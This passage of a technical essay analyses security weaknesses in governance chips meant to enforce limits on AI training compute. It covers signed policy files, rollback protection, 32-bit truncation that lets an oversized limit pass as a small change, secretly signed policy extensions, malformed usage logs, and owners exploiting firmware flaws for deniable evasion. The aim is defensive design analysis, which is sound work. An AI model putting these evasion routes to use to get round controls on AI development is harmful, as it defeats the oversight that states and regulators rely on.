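3. The code will contain errors.
4. Those errors will remain exploitable after somebody discovers them.

Some privileged interpretation is unavoidable if a chip's rules can change, although Petrie's off-switch shows that it can be very small. Delivering the rules as firmware, as flexHEG can, removes the policy parser, but the device still has to read the firmware package, the signatures, the licence and any parameter file. Whatever reads them is effectively privileged, because its result decides whether the chip may run.

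### Why a signed policy is safer than a logo

The best objection is that a hostile owner could not write the policy file. Attackers exploited BootHole through an unsigned configuration file and LogoFAIL through unverified images. A policy would carry signatures from a regulator or a group of states. If the guarantee processor verified the whole file before interpreting it, the owner could choose only among files that the authorities had signed.

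Vendors left the earlier files unsigned because they varied between machines or customers. A policy would be the same for thousands of chips and would come from a central authority that already had signing keys.

This objection holds for the main body of a policy, as long as the device verifies the signature before parsing the policy. A flaw just like BootHole is therefore unlikely in a well-designed chip. But the signature does not protect everything the guarantee processor reads, or ensure that the processor interprets the policy correctly.

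### What the signature does not cover

A device has to read the envelope, meaning the signatures and any certificates attached to the policy, before it can verify anything. With one signer and one built-in key, the envelope can have a fixed length. A vote among several states makes the envelope more complicated, because the number of signatures varies and an update can change who may sign. If the signers use X.509 certificates, the device also needs the kind of parser that failed in NXP's boot ROM.

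Requiring fewer signatures for small changes creates a further difficulty, because the device can't tell whether a change is small until it has read the new values. It must therefore interpret the file before it knows how many signatures to require. A safe procedure would be to check for the smaller number of signatures first, then read the values, then require the rest if any value is out of range.

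Even then, the range check has to agree with the code that enforces the limit. Suppose the permitted maximum is 1,000,000 and a file contains 4,295,967,296. If the range check keeps only 32 bits, it sees:

4,295,967,296 − 4,294,967,296 = 1,000,000

The value passes as a small change. If the enforcement code uses 64 bits, it applies a limit more than 4,000 times the permitted maximum. In that case, a smaller majority has made a change that required a larger one.

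Old policies are a problem because their signatures stay valid. An owner would want to reinstall last year's file if its limit was higher than the current one. The usual defence is rollback protection, which the 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues lists as a requirement. As with SBAT, the device refuses any policy file with a version number below the stored minimum, which has to be in memory that the owner can't reset.

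Rollback protection works only if the device has received the newer policy. Aarne and Petrie point out a way for approvers to get around it. Their system lets some of the approvers extend the current policy when the group can't agree on a new one. A few approvers could publicly sign a stricter policy, secretly sign an extension of the old one, and use the extension in their own data centres. Chips there would hold a genuine, unexpired policy and couldn't detect that a newer one existed.

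The possible remedies are to require more signatures for an extension, to have chips prove remotely which version they are running, and to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs. Each has weaknesses. For example, an owner could claim that the chips unable to prove their version had been lost in transit.

Expiry dates also depend on a trustworthy clock. A device could count its own processing cycles instead, but then an owner could leave chips idle and use the remaining cycles later under the old rules.

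A signatory may be hostile or compromised. Requiring several signatures protects against one stolen key, and the interim report lists stolen and deleted keys among the failures that need further study. A hostile state that helps write the policy is harder to protect against. The other parties would review a proposed file with their own software before signing it. If that software and the chip's parser interpreted an unusual encoding differently, every signature would be genuine, but most of the signers would have misunderstood the file. A format with only one encoding for each value would make such a mismatch much less likely.

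The largest unsigned input is the data about how the chip is used. Enforcing a limit on computation requires a count of the computation done, which the policy's signers can't sign in advance. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which each accelerator attaches a log of operations to the data it sends to others. The receiving device parses the log, adds any new sources to its own, and keeps the higher count for each source it already had. At 28 bytes for each source's identifier and count, a log covering a million accelerators takes up about 30 MB.

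The devices would encrypt and authenticate these messages, so an outsider could not simply insert a false log. But an owner who took control of one guarantee processor could use it to send its neighbours malformed logs that pass authentication. A parser error could then let the owner compromise other processors in the cluster after physically breaking into only one.

For more sophisticated rules, the host computer or the accelerator would describe each operation to the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne estimate about ten operations per second, each with a 1 kB description. Over 90 days, one guarantee processor would have to parse:

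10 × 1,000 bytes × 86,400 seconds × 90 days ≈ 78 GB

A policy file might be less than 100 bytes in the same period. The descriptions also come from software that the chip's user controls, so they resemble GRUB's configuration file much more closely than the policy file does. Petrie and Aarne consider letting developers write the descriptions in a language like C, but warn that this would need careful thought about security. Their alternative is a library of predefined operations, which would be much easier to parse safely. They also suggest that the guarantee processor recompute a random sample of results, which would help expose false descriptions but would not protect the parser from malformed ones.

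Finally, a signature does not ensure that firmware interprets a file as its signers intended. Suppose firmware version 7 reads a compute limit in units of 10^20 operations, while version 8 uses units of 10^18. To set a limit of 10^26 operations for version 8, the authorities sign a file containing the number 100,000,000. A chip still running version 7 reads the limit as 10^28, which is 100 times too high. The Windows supplemental policies failed in a similar way when older software read files meant for newer software. A signed statement of which firmware versions may use the file would prevent this, provided version 7 was already programmed to check it.

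### Whether errors are inevitable

Dalrymple argues that the code need not contain errors. He cites HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as proof that software can be free of exploitable bugs. HACMS used formal verification, which he expects AI to make much cheaper. He thinks defenders can stop software attacks entirely and that physical attacks are the harder problem.

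This is convincing for a policy parser that reads a few numbers, since researchers have already built verified parsers for much harder formats, but less convincing for everything else the guarantee processor would do. Dalrymple says that one remaining task, adding NVIDIA's drivers to seL4 (a verified operating-system core) and then verifying them, would take a lot of effort. The processor would also need code to recognise a training run and to combine counts from many chips. Developers would have to define precisely what that code should do before anyone could prove it correct.

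The overview by Petrie, Dalrymple and colleagues is more cautious than Dalrymple's talk. They consider it implausible that anyone could justifiably trust the mechanisms to be essentially flawless before they had been widely used. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first firmware versions might last only a month, so that bugs could be fixed quickly. The designers evidently expect some errors in early devices. Those errors are more likely to be in the code that evaluates workloads than in a small, verified policy parser.

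### How long an error would last

Forced updates would give flexHEG an advantage over PCs, many of which remained vulnerable to BootHole months after its disclosure. An owner could delay a flexHEG update only until the current rules expired.

Suppose the authorities need 30 days to write, test and approve a fix, and an owner installs the last flawed version just before the fix comes out. The longest exposure after discovery is then 30 days plus the lifetime of that version:

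| Lifetime of each version | Longest exposure after discovery |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 120 days |
| 30 days | 60 days |
| 10 minutes | About 30 days |

Petrie and Aarne report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 chips. Even with monthly updates, an owner who learned of the flaw on the day of its discovery might have time for a run of that length, and an owner who found it first and kept it secret would have longer.

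The table also assumes that the guarantee processor keeps enforcing the expiry date. That is reasonable if the flaw only makes the processor misread one limit. But if memory corruption gives the owner control of the processor, the owner may also be able to disable the expiry check, which could keep the flaw from being repaired. Remote checks would still be useful, because other devices or inspectors might notice that the chip could not prove it had updated.

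Some parts of the design would have to be permanent, including the boot ROM and perhaps the baseline rules. The baseline rules are meant to guarantee owners some use of their chips whatever the authorities later decide, so the authorities must not be able to revoke those rules. Both the overview and the technical report warn that flaws in such a fallback could not be reliably fixed, because owners would have to agree to the repair. An owner who benefited from a loophole would have a reason to refuse.

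Limits on future rules raise a similar conflict. Dalrymple wants approvers to be able to rule out certain kinds of policy permanently, so that owners can trust the system. The overview concludes that this is probably not feasible in early versions, because it would require a formal language for rules and a layer of firmware that nobody could update. An error in that layer would be permanent, like one in a boot ROM.

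### When the owner is the adversary

A usage policy may restrict the device's owner, as signature checks on the Nintendo 3DS did. Owners of AI chips could likewise take as long as they wanted to test malformed files, though they might lose a few chips if the chips lock themselves permanently.

Owners also control what reaches the chip. Petrie and colleagues favour licences that expire unless renewed, because an owner could block any stop command sent to a chip. Renewal forces the owner to install something eventually, but the owner still chooses when. A state could delay installing a stricter policy until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules.

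A company under domestic regulation would also want to avoid being caught. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it might look for firmware flaws or buy information about them, because a flaw can offer plausible deniability. A malformed log could pass for a software fault, while a hole in a sealed enclosure is hard to explain. They compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped cars pass tests dishonestly.

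The biggest difference between physical attacks and firmware flaws may be scale. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that defeating an enclosure takes ten hours of skilled work per chip. An owner with 100,000 chips would need a million hours, or about 500 people working for a year. A firmware flaw has to be found only once, and then the same input may work on every chip running the same version.

Aarne and Petrie treat this as a threat to the stability of a treaty. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning an AI race is worth U, the race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the side that breaks the agreement first wins with probability p. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement does not pay if:

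U × (1 − d) × p < 1

With the example values U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, p must be below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. If rivals detect a violation quickly, p stays close to 0.5. A flaw that removed the restrictions on all of one side's chips at once, while the other side's chips remained restricted, could push p above 0.74. The values are rough and the model is very simple, but it shows why a firmware flaw could endanger an agreement that would survive slow, physical tampering.

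Adding more processors does not necessarily protect against a parser flaw. Ansari calls a central guarantee processor a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and accepting the majority result. That would catch a backdoor in one processor, but a parser error in the shared code would produce the same wrong answer on all three. Petrie's off-switch has thousands of circuits per chip, and he recommends mixing several designs because identical circuits would share any flaw in their logic. For flexHEG, the equivalent would be separately written parsers whose results have to match.

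### When a parser error stops the chip

A governance chip should stop or restrict itself when it has no valid policy, to avoid a repeat of Baton Drop. This is safer for the public, but it makes ordinary parser bugs more disruptive, because a crash that would gain an attacker nothing on a PC could put a data centre out of service.

The authorities could cause such a failure by accident. If they signed a policy that triggered a bug, every chip that installed it would fail in the same way at about the same time. Updates every ten minutes would leave almost no time to try a new policy on a few machines first. The 2024 interim report lists recovery from a bad firmware update without weakening security as a subject for further work.

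Someone could also cause a shutdown deliberately. Aarne and Petrie describe an approver that has found a way around the rules on its own chips and could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign any more updates. They propose lifetime extensions partly to prevent this, but extensions also make it possible to keep old rules in force secretly.

Keeping the last valid policy in force helps only if the authorities publish its replacement well before it expires. If a policy lasts 90 days and the next one appears on day 60, the authorities have 30 days to replace a faulty file before any chip stops. Petrie similarly recommends that licences remain valid for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. But the overlap also lets owners keep using the older rules for those 30 days.

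### One policy in three forms

A policy might limit each training run to 10^26 operations and expire on 31 March 2027. Its drafters have to decide what "expire" means before they choose a format. On that date, the limit could disappear, the chip could stop, or the chip could fall back to baseline rules. If the drafters intend the chip to stop but the firmware removes the limit, the policy fails whatever its format.

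The simplest form has fixed fields, here with a single signer:

| Position in the file | Contents | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 0–3 | Format number | 1 |
| Bytes 4–7 | Policy version | 12 |
| Bytes 8–11 | Limit, in units of 10^20 operations | 1,000,000 |
| Bytes 12–15 | Expiry, in days after 1 January 2026 | 454 |
| Bytes 16–79 | Signature | 64 bytes |

The device copies exactly 80 bytes and checks the signature over the first 16 with a built-in key before interpreting any of the data. It then checks the format number, refuses a version lower than the one it has stored, and applies the two values. If there were several signers, each would need its own fixed slot. The parser reads no lengths, so the main risks are errors of units, as in the example of versions 7 and 8, and mistakes in comparing the values.

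The second form uses nested, tagged data, as certificates do:

```
policy
  version: 12
  rules
    rule: compute limit
      applies to: each training run
      maximum: 10^26
      expires: 2027-03-31
  signer's certificate
  signature
```

A tagged format is easier to extend, because the authorities can add a rule without moving the others. But with the certificate and signature inside the structure, the device has to parse tags and lengths before it can verify anything. After verification, it still has to handle a limit that appears twice, a missing expiry date, or a tag it has never seen, the case in which the older Windows boot managers failed.

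The third form is a small program:

```
if operations_in_run > 10^26 or today > 2027-03-31:
    stop
```

A signed policy could be a program that stops a run if it is over a size limit or if the expiry date has passed. A program can express almost any rule, but the device needs an interpreter to run it, and the interpreter can contain bugs like those developers found in GRUB's. The interpreter must also limit how long a program may run, or a faulty loop could hang the chip. The program itself can be wrong too. If its author wrote "and" instead of "or", the chip would stop only runs that were over the limit after the expiry date. Until then it would allow runs of any size, even though the signature was valid and the interpreter worked correctly.

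| | Fixed fields | Nested tagged data | Small program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreted before verification | Nothing | Tags, lengths and a certificate | Nothing but a length, if the program is in a fixed envelope |
| Typical errors afterwards | Wrong units, mistaken comparisons | Bad lengths, duplicates, missing or unknown fields | Interpreter bugs, endless loops, faulty logic |
| To add a kind of rule | New format number and new firmware | New tag, and firmware that understands it | New program, if the interpreter already has the data it needs |

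The danger before verification depends more on the envelope than on the format inside it. Tagged data could also go in a fixed envelope, with its length and signature at known positions. The formats would then differ in how much work remains after the signature check passes.

The three forms also differ less in flexibility than they appear to. For example, regulators might want to count several jobs as one run if the jobs exchange results. A new program could express this rule immediately, but applying it would require data on which jobs were communicating. If the guarantee processor did not already collect that data, all three forms would need a firmware update.

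When flexHEG delivers rules as firmware, it effectively uses the third form, with the processor as the interpreter. This avoids a separate policy interpreter, but a mistake in a rule can then affect anything the firmware controls. It would be safer to put the rules in firmware, with full review and every required signature, and the limits and dates in a small file of fixed fields. The parameter file in Petrie and Aarne's design could serve this purpose. For emergencies, the firmware could include extra rules that stay off until a signed file activates them, much as Intel On Demand activates dormant features. This would allow a fast response only to foreseen emergencies. The guarantee processor would also still have to parse the owner's usage data.
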